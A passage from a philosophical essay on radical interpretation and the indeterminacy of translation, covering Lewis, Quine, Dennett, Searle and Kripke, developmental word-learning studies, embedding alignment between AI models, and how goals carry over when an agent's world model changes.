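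That leaves two motives, feeding the cat and pleasing the neighbour. The Rationalization Principle of 1974 doesn't determine which one Karl has because, as Elliott points out, it covers only what Karl does, not what he would do. Lewis later used a stronger requirement, which he called fit. In a simplified version, a probability function *P* and a utility function *U* fit Karl's state only if, whatever evidence *e* he received, he would then choose an action with the highest expected utility according to *P*(· | *e*) and *U*.

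To apply this to Karl, suppose that giving up the milk lowers his utility by 0.2 units and that doing nothing is worth 0. A fed cat is worth 1 on one interpretation, and a pleased neighbour is worth 1 on the other. Karl is 90% sure that the cat will come and, on an ordinary morning, 90% sure that the neighbour will see him. If he learned that the neighbour was away, he would be only 5% sure of being seen.

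| Karl's motive | Utility of putting out milk on an ordinary morning | Utility if he learns that the neighbour is away |
|---|---|---|
| To feed the cat | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| To please the neighbour | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 |

If Karl would still put out the milk after the neighbour went away, he isn't doing it just to please the neighbour. There can be a fact about whether he would, even if the neighbour never goes away.

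Fit alone doesn't rule out some strange interpretations, such as the one on which the machine in the vault expects fakes and wants them. Lewis therefore added what he now called principles of humanity, which directly limit the contents of beliefs and desires. Elliott describes three kinds of limit. Some desires make no sense as basic desires, such as a craving for a saucer of mud. Some hypotheses are too implausible to believe before there is any evidence for them. And some contents are too gerrymandered for anyone to believe or desire, which Lewis used his eligible properties to rule out. Elliott thinks later writers have overemphasized these properties, since they were only one factor among several.

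### Nearly rational, and one of a kind

In reply to the objection that nobody is as rational as the formulas require, Elliott says that Lewis never thought anyone was. Lewis used probabilities and utilities to describe an ideal, and thought that common sense credits people with only "a modicum of rationality". Karl can be forgetful, bad at arithmetic and sometimes foolish, as long as he is more rational than not.

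The 1974 paper also makes it sound as if we should interpret Karl without considering other people. Lewis (1983) corrected this in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*. A state of a pocket calculator's circuits might count as storing a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of the same model. A faulty calculator in that state also has the number in its register, even if the state doesn't do its usual job there. Likewise, Karl might count as believing that he is a fool because he is in the state that normally plays that belief's role in human beings, even if it plays a different role in him.

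This gives the interpreter more evidence, since other people's neighbours do go away. It doesn't help when the tie affects the whole kind. If every vault machine of the same model would act the same way whether it wanted diamonds or fakes, we would learn nothing new by studying more of them.

### A missing constraint?

Lewis accepted two kinds of indeterminacy. Quine's examples persuaded him that the meanings of whole sentences don't settle what individual words refer to, unless there is a further constraint on words. He also accepted that sometimes no interpretation meets all the constraints perfectly and several compromises are equally good. The confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example.

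He would not accept that two perfect interpretations could disagree about Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed such disagreement, he wrote, it would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

As a reply to Quine, Lewis's view assumes what Quine denied, that the full set of constraints allows only one interpretation. Lewis called this a credo, and no example of two interpretations that meet every known constraint could refute it, because he would conclude that he had overlooked a constraint. Quine could also ask what makes the added constraint the right one, since a different one might have favoured the other interpretation.

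Lewis answered that the constraints come from a common-sense theory of persons, which gives words like "belief" and "desire" their meaning. A missing constraint would then be something we already accept but haven't put into words. Elliott compares this to grammar, whose rules most speakers follow but can't state. On this reading, the credo is a prediction that common sense is rich enough to decide between any two seriously different interpretations.

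I doubt that it is. People developed their common-sense view of one another for everyday use, and as Elliott stresses, Lewis expected it to give little guidance in strange cases. By 1983, Lewis was saying that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the best schemes of interpretation are equally good but conflict. We could then credit Karl only with what the schemes agree on or, "more daringly", with everything that any of them assigns to him. This is much closer to Quine's position than the credo suggests, although Lewis still expected far fewer ties than Quine did.

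### Dennett's patterns and Williams's reasons

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett described a way to predict what something will do. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, then assume it will act rationally. You can often predict a chess computer's next move this way without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts a wide range of something's behaviour, it really has beliefs and desires, and no deeper fact lies behind the pattern that makes the predictions work. He therefore didn't think that a tie between interpretations called for another constraint.

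It follows that two ways of ascribing beliefs to someone might predict equally well, perhaps failing in different places, and that neither would then be the correct one. Dennett illustrated this with a small crossword with two complete solutions. He thought such ties were very unlikely for anything as complicated as a person, just as they are for a large crossword. So he and Lewis could agree on roughly how definite to expect Karl's beliefs to be. But if a perfect tie turned up, they would disagree about what to conclude, because Dennett would see nothing left to discover.

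Robert Williams, who worked out the rabbit-stage interpretation of English, rebuilt Lewis's programme in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). On his view, as Siantonas summarises it, the correct interpretation makes the subject as rational as possible. This takes more than consistency, because someone could consistently believe that the world ends just beyond the farthest place they will ever see, and never act any differently from the rest of us. Williams also requires that, as far as possible, people believe what their evidence supports and act on good reasons. By that standard the ordinary interpretation makes people more rational, because nobody's evidence supports the belief that the world ends there.

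Under Lewis's version of charity, as under Davidson's, two translators who disagree about whether beams grow uphill will translate "dalu" differently. On Williams's view, however, the correct translation depends on what the physicist *ought* to believe, and at least one of the translators may be wrong about that.

But this helps only if the evidence supports one theory over the other. Both theories fit every measurement, so the reason for preferring one has to be something like simplicity, and in Upland the other theory is simpler. Williams stays mostly neutral about what makes a belief rational, according to Siantonas, so he leaves it to others to find a standard of simplicity that doesn't depend on one's language.

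### Whose reason?

*The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* objects that Lewis turns evidence about Karl into an account of ourselves. If we assume from the start that Karl reasons and values things as we do, it is no surprise that he turns out to be intelligible.

Lewis anticipated the objection that the standard is only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a good answer for someone trying to find out about Karl, since interpreters can use only their own judgement. But Lewis was asking what makes it true that Karl has the beliefs he has, and his reply is a weaker answer to that question, because Karl's beliefs presumably don't depend on who is interpreting him.

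Williams avoids this difficulty by appealing to reason itself instead of the interpreter's opinions, but his approach then has trouble with people who are not very reasonable. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, objects to making rationality a precondition of having a mind. He describes a part of the mind, modelled on Freud's id, that engages in infantile wish-fulfilment and so breaks the rules that charity assumes. His argument requires only that such a part be possible, not that Freud's theory be true. Lewis could probably accept one unreasonable part, because he was willing to treat a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit and required only that people be more rational than not. The objection is more serious for a theory that looks for the most rational interpretation, since it may explain away irrationality that is really there.

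In some cases we can check whether we are projecting. The principle of humanity implies that Paul is talking about the man in front of him, and if we asked him which man he meant, he would presumably point to that man. If Karl would put out milk only when the neighbour was watching, we would have to give up the kinder account of his motives, however natural we found it.

Humanity matters most to Lewis for breaking ties between interpretations that fit equally well with everything Karl would do, and no such check is possible there. Elliott compares this role to choosing the unit and zero point of a temperature scale. The comparison seems to help Quine more than Lewis, because we choose a zero point for convenience, and nobody thinks water really freezes at 0 rather than 32.

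## Why translators agree: shared standards of similarity

Two linguists who visited the village separately would almost certainly both translate "gavagai" as "rabbit". Neither would need a principle of humanity to do so, and the village children learn the word without any principles. If rival translation manuals are as easy to find as Quine thought, this agreement needs explaining. His explanation starts with the standards of similarity a learner must have before learning any words.

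### What a learner treats as alike

Suppose adults praise a child a dozen times for saying "Red" when something red is in view. The next red thing will differ a little from the first twelve. Quine pointed out that unless the child already finds it more similar to them than a blue thing is, the praise will encourage the child to say "Red" to the blue thing just as much. Training therefore can't be the source of all our standards of similarity, because it works only on a creature that already has some. Quine called this "a commonplace of behavioral psychology" in his essay "Natural Kinds", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*.

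Quine pictured standards of similarity as a space in which similar stimulations lie close together. An experimenter can map a person's space by rewarding some responses and discouraging others. In an example from *Word and Object*, the experimenter rewards a child for saying "Red" when shown crimson and discourages the same response to yellow. If the child then says "Red" to pink but not to orange, crimson is closer to pink than to orange in the child's space. The child's hesitation is a further clue to these distances.

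A response that is no longer rewarded dies out, which psychologists call extinction. Suppose a baby babbles "Mama" just as its mother's face approaches and a breeze blows, and the mother is delighted. At first the baby will tend to repeat the word when it next feels a breeze or sees her face. Nobody rewards it for saying "Mama" at a breeze, so it eventually says the word only when it sees her face.

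The method can even detect differences too small for the child to notice. If the child can tell *A* from *C* but can't tell either from *B*, then *B* must differ slightly from both. But a single measure of distance may not be enough. When a child is learning "Ball", a red ball may count as closer to a green ball than to a red handkerchief, and when the child is learning "Red", the order may reverse.

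Quine (1995), in *From Stimulus to Science*, distinguished perceived similarity from similarity in which nerve endings are stimulated. A rectangle seen from two angles triggers quite different receptors, yet we readily treat the two views as alike.

Davidson warned that the tests might create the standards of similarity they seem to reveal. Quine proposed giving the tests to different children in different orders. If the results were still much the same, the tests probably hadn't created the standards. But he saw that this check can identify inborn standards only where children share them, so it would miss any unusual standards a child was born with.

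### How the standards came to match

Each person's similarity space is private, and no two people have the same nerve endings, so it is puzzling that their standards of similarity agree. Quine raised this puzzle using apes that have one alarm call for leopards and another for eagles. The calls are useful only if scenes that are alike for the caller are usually alike for the listeners too.

Kemp (2017), in *Quine, publicity, and pre-established harmony*, explains the test that Quine proposed for whether two people's standards match. We never compare one person's nerves with the other's. We ask whether events that are similar for the first person are also similar for the second. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances in the two people's spaces, their standards match to the extent that, for any scenes *x*, *y* and *z*:

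*d*₁(*x*, *y*) < *d*₁(*x*, *z*) exactly when *d*₂(*x*, *y*) < *d*₂(*x*, *z*)

Quine called the match a "pre-established harmony", a phrase from Leibniz, who thought God had arranged for separate minds to agree. Quine attributed the match to natural selection instead. In another passage of "Natural Kinds" (reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012), he reasoned that our sense of similarity presumably evolved because it fits regularities in nature well enough for us to predict what will happen. People inherited much the same standards because they have common ancestors and live in similar surroundings. Kemp compares this to the way we all prefer the taste of sugar to that of turpentine, despite differences in our anatomy.

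Quine also thought that language helps keep these standards shared, because hearing how others use a word corrects anyone who starts to drift from them.

Kemp observes that the harmony would help to explain why children learn language so easily and why people can apparently translate any human language into any other, though Quine didn't draw either conclusion. Natural selection could well have given us a common way of noticing rabbits, thunder and the sounds of speech, but Kemp thinks the harmony may not extend to grammar. It probably doesn't produce agreement about theories either, because, as Quine wrote in "Natural Kinds", science replaces our inborn sense of similarity with its own standards. For example, whales look like fish, and we had to learn to group them with cows. The harmony therefore explains why linguists agree about "Gavagai", where Quine thought behaviour settled the translation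 of the whole sentence anyway, but it does little to explain how they would agree about the foreign physicist's "dalu".

### What two-year-olds do with a new word

Quine thought that a small child who says "Rabbit" isn't referring to an object until the child learns to use expressions such as "the same" and "another". Before then, he thought, the child uses the word like "Cold", as something to say in certain circumstances. *Ontological Categories Guide Young Children's Inductions of Word Meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1991) tested whether children distinguish objects from substances before they learn the English grammar that marks the difference, as in "a cup" but "some sand".

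The experimenters showed two-year-olds an unfamiliar solid object, gave it an invented name, and asked them to choose between an object of the same shape in another material and some pieces of the original material. They did the same with unfamiliar substances, such as creams and gels, arranged in distinctive shapes. The children applied the name of a solid object to things that matched it in shape and number, but ignored shape and number when applying the name of a substance. The results did not depend on how much of the relevant grammar a child had mastered, or on whether the experimenter's wording suggested an object or a substance.

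Soja and her colleagues concluded that Quine was wrong to think that children get the distinction from language. Their result counts against that claim about learning, but it is weaker evidence about reference, because a child who took the new word to mean "undetached part of such an object" would have made the same choice. The new whole object has undetached parts, and the loose pieces are no longer attached to anything.

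Imai and Gentner (1997), in *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Early Word Meaning*, repeated the study with English and Japanese speakers aged two, two and a half and four, and with adults. Japanese grammar does not distinguish nouns for objects from nouns for substances. The experimenters used complex objects such as a wooden whisk, simple objects such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax, and substances such as sand in an S-shape. Even the two-year-olds in both countries treated complex objects differently from substances, so this distinction doesn't seem to depend on English grammar. But for simple objects and substances, English speakers relied more on shape and Japanese speakers more on material.

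An English-speaking linguist and a Japanese-speaking one might therefore make different first guesses about a villager's word for a lump of wax. This is an ordinary disagreement, which they could settle by showing the villager wax in a different shape.

Li, Dunham and Carey (2009), in *Of Substance*, found the same difference in five experiments and extended the finding to Mandarin speakers. The difference disappeared in a sixth experiment, which did not ask people to interpret a noun. The researchers concluded that English speakers see lumps of wax the same way other speakers do, but expect an unfamiliar noun to name objects because so many English nouns do.

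Another challenge is that the preference for shape that children in these studies share may come partly from the words they already know. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith and colleagues (2002) spent several weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for groups of objects that were alike in shape. The children then began to extend other new names by shape, and outside the laboratory they learned object names faster than untrained children. Quine can accept that language contributes to the preference, since he thought it helps keep people's standards in line, but it means we can't attribute all the agreement to evolution.

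### Dolan's bilinguals

Dolan (1967), in *A Note on Quine's Theory of Radical Translation*, argues that Quine relied on a kind of agreement that his theory could not explain. Quine left the translation of sentences like "Bachelor" to linguists who become bilingual, but Dolan points out that one bilingual is not enough. For a bilingual who caught a rabbit at the age of twelve, "Gavagai" and "Lo, an animal of the sort I caught when I was twelve" might have the same stimulus meaning. To exclude such accidents, a sentence and its translation must have the same stimulus meaning for every bilingual.

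Quine's method for bilinguals therefore depends on a premise that Dolan labels (P): for every foreign occasion sentence, there is an English sentence that has the same stimulus meaning for all bilinguals. Dolan finds (P) plausible but notes that only research could establish it. If it is true, there must be an explanation for it.

Dolan concludes that people learning a language must use evidence that Quine left out. Quine's tests for a linguist without bilingual informants can't explain why translators agree, because by his own account they don't settle how to translate sentences like "Bachelor". Copying among bilinguals can't explain it either, since a person could learn the foreign language without ever meeting another bilingual. If Dolan is right, Quine has shown only that part of the evidence leaves translation open, and the full evidence might settle it.

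Dolan considered the alternative explanation that bilinguals agree because of an inborn mechanism in the human brain, and rejected it for two reasons. First, it explains nothing until somebody says what the mechanism does. Second, if the mechanism makes everyone divide the world into rabbits rather than rabbit stages, the linguist has no reason to hesitate over "gavagai", which undermines the inscrutability of reference. Dolan admitted that a mechanism might be strong enough to make bilinguals agree and still too weak to settle what they mean, but thought nobody should rest a theory on that mere possibility.

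Quine's later account of similarity offers a partial answer by describing a mechanism of roughly this kind, an inborn tendency to treat certain stimulations as alike. Rabbits and rabbit stages produce the same stimulations, so people can share this tendency without its favouring either translation.

Shared standards of similarity don't explain why translators agree about "Bachelor", because bachelors don't look alike. Bilinguals presumably agree about that sentence because they have learned what Spanish and English speakers each infer from it, for instance that a man who marries stops being a bachelor. Dolan is right that Quine's short list of tests leaves out much of this evidence. But the evidence is still about what people would say and when, and the indeterminacy thesis, as Quine put it to Chomsky, concerns all possible observations of verbal behaviour. Dolan's argument therefore leaves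 open whether a complete list of tests would still allow rival manuals.

### From agreement to correctness

Two friends who lose each other in a strange city, without phones, may both go to the main railway station because it stands out to both of them. Their meeting there doesn't show that the station was the correct meeting place all along. Similarly, if whole rabbits stand out to all human beings, linguists will agree on translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" whether or not there is a further fact about what "gavagai" refers to.

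Their agreement would be weak evidence even for someone who believes in such a fact. Let *R* be the hypothesis that "gavagai" refers to rabbits, *S* the hypothesis that it refers to rabbit stages, and *A* the fact that all the linguists choose "rabbit". By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

*P*(*R* | *A*) / *P*(*S* | *A*) = [*P*(*R*) / *P*(*S*)] × [*P*(*A* | *R*) / *P*(*A* | *S*)]

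If the linguists would choose "rabbit" in either case, *P*(*A* | *R*) and *P*(*A* | *S*) are equal, and their agreement does not change the odds between *R* and *S*. Their agreement does count as evidence against the hypothesis that "Gavagai" means "Horse", because they would not have agreed on "Rabbit" if villagers had said "Gavagai" only when they saw horses.

A nativist, who holds that much of the mind's structure is inborn, can object that the villagers have the same bias as the linguists. On this view, the bias determines what the villagers mean as well as guiding the linguists' guesses. Children attach a new word to an existing way of representing things, and if human brains represent whole, lasting bodies, then "gavagai" refers to rabbits because the children who learned it never considered anything else. Quine himself had written in an earlier essay, which Dolan quotes, that everyone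 is likely to see a rabbit "first and foremost as a unitary whole".

This is a better argument than the appeal to agreement because it gives a cause in the speakers. Quine accepted more inborn structure than people often suppose. According to Kemp, Quine agreed with Chomsky that all learning requires some inborn structure, but doubted that it had to be specific to language.

The nativist still has to explain how a mechanism in the brain gives a word its reference. Saying that the word refers to whatever the mechanism evolved to detect doesn't settle whether it refers to rabbits or rabbit stages. Every time one of our ancestors caught a rabbit, that ancestor also caught a rabbit stage, so natural selection would have favoured detectors of either equally. The nativist needs a further principle to choose between them. Lewis's appeal to eligibility would help little, since it barely favours rabbits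 over their stages, and Quine apparently didn't want this kind of help. Hubálek (2025) quotes a note in which Quine wrote, "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds."

### Learners with different standards

We have no evolutionary reason to expect a machine to share our standards of similarity. Psychologists can compare a person's standards with a model's by showing both the same three things and asking which is the odd one out. If the three are a fire engine, a tomato and a bicycle, someone who goes by colour will reject the bicycle, and someone who goes by use will reject the tomato.

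Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, applied this test to networks that process images. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. Because people disagree, even a perfect predictor could match only about two thirds of their choices. The best networks matched about half. Making a network larger hardly helped, but changing its training data or the task it learned made much more difference.

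In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 kinds of object from language models, some of which could also process images. They summarised these choices with 66 dimensions, many of which were easy to interpret, and the objects fell into groups much like those that people form.

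Such a resemblance can hide a difference in what the judgments of similarity are based on. Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, found that an image network relied mainly on visual properties, while people relied more on what things are. A creature that relied mainly on visual properties might agree with us about most rabbits but group a grey rabbit with a grey stone.

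### Matching two spaces without a dictionary

A model represents a text internally as a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar texts usually get similar embeddings. Two models may give the same text quite different embeddings. The usual way to convert one model's embeddings into the other's is to give both models the same texts and compare the results, which is like having a bilingual informant. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this without shared texts. Their method, vec2vec, learns to convert embeddings in both directions through a common space. It is trained so that converted embeddings look like genuine embeddings of the other model, and so that converting an embedding there and back returns roughly the original.

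In the best cases, the converted embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the ones the second model would have produced, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. For some pairs of models, the method correctly matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings. It did less well with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions.

Earlier work on human languages shows how such methods can fail. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau and colleagues, 2018) matched English words with Spanish ones using only the patterns in which each language's words occur, and the first choice was right about 82% of the time. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tried the method on English and Finnish and got almost nothing right. The method also failed when the texts in the two languages were about different subjects.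 Later methods have done better on such pairs.

These methods depend on the two spaces having similar shapes, and the shape must also be uneven enough to allow only one match. Suppose each of two models represents just three states of a water tank, with these distances between them:

| Pair of states | Distance in each model |
|---|---|
| hot and lukewarm | 1 |
| cold and lukewarm | 1 |
| hot and cold | 2 |

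If two models represent only hot and cold, matching hot with hot and cold with cold preserves the distance between them, but so does swapping the two. If both models also represent steam at a distance of 1 from hot and ice at a distance of 3 from cold, the swap fails because it would have to pair steam with ice, and those distances differ. A richer model therefore usually leaves fewer possible matches, which may be why the method succeeds with embeddings of ordinary text.

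Both of the models that Jha and colleagues align have also learned from human writing. They are more like two people from the same village than a linguist and a stranger, so we can't infer from the alignment's success how well the method would work on a system that had learned from something else. And if the only match is between one model's "rabbit" and the other's, a proxy function can still reinterpret both words together without changing any distance.

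## Indeterminacy at home: one's own words and one's own past goals

When a neighbour says that there is a rabbit in the garden, you take her to mean that there is a rabbit in the garden. Philosophers call this homophonic translation, because it pairs each of her words with the word of yours that sounds the same. Quine held that this is still translation, and that a perverse and ingenious listener could use a different scheme that also fits everything the neighbour would say in any circumstances, but credits her with opinions nobody had imagined she held.

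We sometimes depart from homophonic translation, for instance when we decide that a friend uses "yawl" to mean "ketch." Quine thought we could do the same with the whole language.

### Out by one manual and back by another

A late passage in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* gives Quine's method for building such a scheme. Given two rival manuals for a foreign language, you translate an English sentence into that language with one manual and back into English with the other.

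Manual A translates the physicist's word "dalu" as "length", and manual B translates it as "length divided by 2^*h*", where *h* is 0 in the valley and 1 on the mountain. The neighbour says, "A beam is as long on the mountain as in the valley."

1. Manual A takes her remark to the foreign sentence for "A beam has the same dalu on the mountain as in the valley."
2. Manual B takes that sentence to "A beam is twice as long on the mountain as in the valley."

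Translating out by manual B and back by manual A gives a different result. By manual B, length is dalu multiplied by 2^*h*, so if two beams are equal in length, the mountain beam must have half the dalu of the other. Manual A equates half the dalu with half the length, so under this translation the neighbour believes that beams shrink by half on the way up.

Asking her would help no more than asking the physicist did. If you use the first route and she protests, "Beams don't grow!", you will take her to be denying that length divided by 2^*h* grows, which is what someone who thinks beams double in length would say.

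The recipe starts with two rival manuals for a foreign language, so it gives no new reason to believe that such rivals exist. Someone who doubts that they do can therefore also doubt that English has rival manuals.

A translator also has to stick to one scheme, because translating the neighbour's first remark homophonically and her next one by the detour will make her seem to contradict herself. In *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, Gregory imagines two linguists with different manuals who spend an evening talking to the same villager. The conversation goes well, but when they compare notes afterwards, one thinks they were discussing the villager's religion and the other thinks it was particle physics.

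Quine found it ironic that people notice the indeterminacy of translation more readily in their own language than in a foreign one, since the foreign case gives us two translation manuals to compare.

### Taking one's own words at face value

If the neighbour's word "rabbit" could refer to rabbit stages, it seems yours could too. Any explanation you give of what you refer to will consist of more words, and somebody can ask what those refer to.

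Quine answered this regress by saying that we ask what words refer to only within some background language, whose own words we take at face value. Within English, "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is true and trivial. He wrote that "inscrutability of reference emerges only in translation" (quoted in George 2014, *Quine's Indeterminacy*).

This lets you say, truly, that your word "rabbit" refers to rabbits and not to rabbit stages or cabbages, but it doesn't give you a fact that makes the homophonic translation of your words right and its rivals wrong. A villager can say just as confidently that "gavagai" refers to gavagais, and that won't help a linguist learn whether gavagais are rabbits or rabbit stages.

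Quine can still look inconsistent. Suppose Smith speaks English exactly as Quine does. According to Quine, we can correctly take Smith's "rabbit" to refer to something other than rabbits, while Quine's own "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Yet each has the same evidence about the other.

George thinks the contradiction appears only if we treat reference as a natural relation like fatherhood, which either holds between two things or doesn't. For Quine, saying that Smith refers to rabbits is just choosing a manual that pairs Smith's word with our word "rabbit". Quine doesn't choose a manual when he says what his own word refers to, because he is already using the word. If he imagines being in Smith's place and giving Quine's words some strange translation, he is imagining interpreting somebody else, in words that would seem as obvious to him as "rabbit" does now. He has no position outside every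 language from which to doubt all his words at once.

This removes the contradiction, but it makes "refers" work differently in the two cases. George accepts this and points out that many expressions behave the same way. For example, other people find out that you are in pain by observing you, but you don't find out that way yourself.

George also separates two claims that Quine conflated. The first is that what other people refer to is relative to a translation manual, and the second is that more than one manual is correct. You could accept the first and still think that only one manual passes every test.

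### "But I know what I mean"

John Searle argued in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987) that Quine had refuted himself. Each of us knows that meaning a rabbit is different from meaning an undetached rabbit part, even though the same stimulations would prompt us to say either. Quine's behaviourism implies that there is no such difference, so Searle concluded that it is false and that Quine's argument is an excellent demonstration of this.

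He added that if the thesis were true, we couldn't understand it, because "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" would sound to us like two ways of saying the same thing. He also thought that Quine had no right to take English at face value, writing that for a consistent behaviourist "the mother tongue is the mother of indeterminacy".

Gregory answers that we can tell the two expressions apart without appealing to inner meanings, because they play different roles in English. That is why the rabbit-stage manual also had to change the translation of "is the same as". So a behaviourist can understand the thesis.

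That leaves Searle's claim to know which of the two he means. According to Gregory, when Searle looks inward, he observes only his own readiness to translate himself homophonically. When somebody asks what a word means, we offer other words, and we stop when the conversation can go on.

It is hard to say what the inner evidence could be. The sentence "I mean rabbits, not rabbit parts" is itself made of words, and a thorough reinterpretation of them will make it true whatever "rabbit" refers to. A mental picture of a rabbit is also a picture of its parts. Searle could reply that he knows what he means without relying on words or pictures, but Gregory complains that Searle never explains what this knowledge is.

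Still, as *Objections to Quine* (2017) points out, Quine assumed from the start that inner evidence is irrelevant to meaning, so his argument can't show that psychological meanings are unreal. Someone who never accepted his behaviourism can agree with Gregory about introspection without being persuaded of indeterminacy.

### What makes a "yes" a yes?

George thinks Quine has a worse problem. A correct manual has to fit speakers' dispositions to assent to sentences and dissent from them, so Quine must be able to say what assent is.

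Assent can't be a mental act of agreement, because Quine allowed only publicly observable evidence. He once suggested that it might be a pattern of muscle activity, but nobody can see that in ordinary conversation, and different people have different muscle fibres. Quine himself had asked how we would identify assent on Mars. He usually said that assent is just an utterance or gesture, but that leaves open which ones count. His method of repeating a villager's remarks back to him helps a linguist find the word for yes, but it doesn't define assent.

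The natural answer is that a villager assents by making whatever sound a correct manual translates as "Yes". George objects that this is circular:

- A manual is correct if it matches sentences that have the same stimulus meaning.
- The stimulus meaning of a sentence depends on what prompts speakers to assent to it.
- Speakers assent when they say whatever a correct manual translates as "Yes".

Nobody notices this circularity in their own language, because saying "Yes" in English is assenting. Quine's late appeal to smooth conversation avoids the circularity, but George finds the idea too vague to support any argument that more than one translation manual would work.

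A defender of Quine could try describing the evidence without mentioning assent. The linguist can record that villagers say "Evet" when they see a rabbit and hear "Gavagai?", and then test a guess about "Evet" together with the rest of a manual. This avoids the circularity but gives Quine less than he wanted, because the linguist still has to assume that people mostly say what they believe. George concludes that nobody can describe behaviour both independently of translation and informatively about meaning. If George is right, the problem with Quine's thesis is that Quine never managed to state it precisely, not that it is false.

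### Did you mean plus?

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar question about one's own past. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer is 5, because by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus", which Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* defines as follows:

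*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 make 125 and that your memory is perfect, but asks what fact about you made it true that you meant plus.

You could say that you learned to add by pushing two heaps of marbles together and counting them. The sceptic will reply that by "count" you meant "quount", which gives the same results as counting except for large heaps. Any rule you cite will itself consist of words that you have used only a limited number of times.

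A better reply is that if someone had asked you last year for 68 + 57, you would have said 125. This reply could be enough for Quine, because a manual that translates your old "plus" as "quus" does not fit all your dispositions. Such a manual is therefore much easier to rule out than one that translates "rabbit" as "rabbit stage", which fits everything you would ever say.

Kripke's sceptic rejects the dispositional reply because it describes only what you would have said. If you meant plus, 125 is supposed to be the answer you *ought* to give to 68 + 57. Someone who always forgets to carry the one is disposed to give wrong answers, but we don't conclude that they mean some other function.

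Kripke's sceptic lets you cite any fact, including facts about your private thoughts, whereas Quine allowed only behaviour. *The meaning paradox* (2020) therefore treats Kripke's argument as an answer to Searle. If even a complete view of your mind would not reveal whether you meant plus, insisting that you know what you mean does not help.

But the argument also leads much further than Quine wanted to go, since he needs some translations to be wrong, such as "Horse" for "Gavagai". If no fact settles what you meant last year, none settles what you mean today, and nobody has ever meant anything by any word. Kripke's Wittgenstein finds this intolerable and proposes that we may say someone means plus when enough of her answers agree with ours. One could also conclude that the sceptic demands too much of a fact about meaning.

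### Wanting something before you could tell it from something else

Kripke's question also applies to goals. The machine that kept a tank of water hot had a goal stated in terms of warmth. When it learned about molecules, it had to choose whether to interpret warmth as their average energy or their total energy. Was one of these its goal all along?

Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, suggests that people face the same difficulty. An ontological crisis, Peter de Blanc's term, occurs when an agent's goals refer to things that are missing from its new world model. One commenter replied that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. But the hard cases are discoveries that split something we had always treated as one thing, and the discovery of atoms didn't divide apples into two kinds that anyone had to choose between.

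Wei Dai's main example is the self. In our everyday model of the world, the self, other people and inert matter are basic elements. You can be selfish by favouring whatever is labelled "self", without describing what a self is. People who learn physics mostly keep this model and consult physics when it is useful, so they never have to decide which arrangements of particles would count as them. Wei Dai doubts that this will still work if people can have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

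Suppose that Nora has always wanted to survive and has never thought about duplication. She then hears of a machine that scans a person, destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, with the same memories and character. Here are two goals she might have had:

- *G*₁: that someone with her memories and character goes on living in this body.
- *G*₂: that someone with her memories and character goes on living in some body.

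Until now, every choice she made to protect her life has served both.

On one view, her goal already covered the machine. If she would have refused to enter it at any time in her life, however anyone described it, that is a good reason to say she had *G*₁, just as your readiness to answer 125 is a good reason to say you meant plus. But if she would have said yes to a machine for "travelling" and no to the same machine for "copying", her dispositions would favour neither goal.

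Another commenter gave a different defense of the view that old goals already have content. The world causes you to form a picture of it, and you judge the picture by your values. If *M*(*w*) is the picture you would form of a world *w*, and *U* is the value you give to a picture, then *U*(*M*(*w*)) is a value for the world itself. The commenter concluded that your goals were about the real world all along, and you hadn't worked out what they implied.

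This works less well for Nora than for apples, because the formula assumes that only one person is forming the picture. If the machine leaves her original body alive for a week, the copy will apply the label "self" to itself and be glad to have survived, while the original will apply it to the body that is about to die. Both use Nora's values and her way of forming pictures, but they disagree about whether she is getting what she wanted.

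At the other extreme, one might say that her goal had no content that could carry over. An argument from her past choices alone proves too much, since those choices also fit the goal of surviving until next Tuesday. Wei Dai gives a better reason, which is that many people dislike arbitrary moral rules and would want a principled translation of our values into the terms of physics. Evolution put our everyday model together piecemeal, so there may be no such translation. A commenter objected that the real problem is having too many translations. If Wei Dai's imagined robot, built to collect spare change, is only required to keep collecting change in its original surroundings, it could have a great many different goals elsewhere. The two worries are compatible, because many translations may fit the old cases with no principled reason to choose any one of them.

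The remaining possibility is that Nora's goal had partial content. It settled the kinds of cases she had met and left duplication open. We can represent it by both goals at once, and say that she definitely preferred one outcome to another only if it ranks higher under both.

| Outcome | *G*₁ | *G*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| She lives on in the ordinary way | 1 | 1 |
| The machine destroys her body and builds a copy | 0 | 1 |
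| She dies and there is no copy | 0 | 0 |

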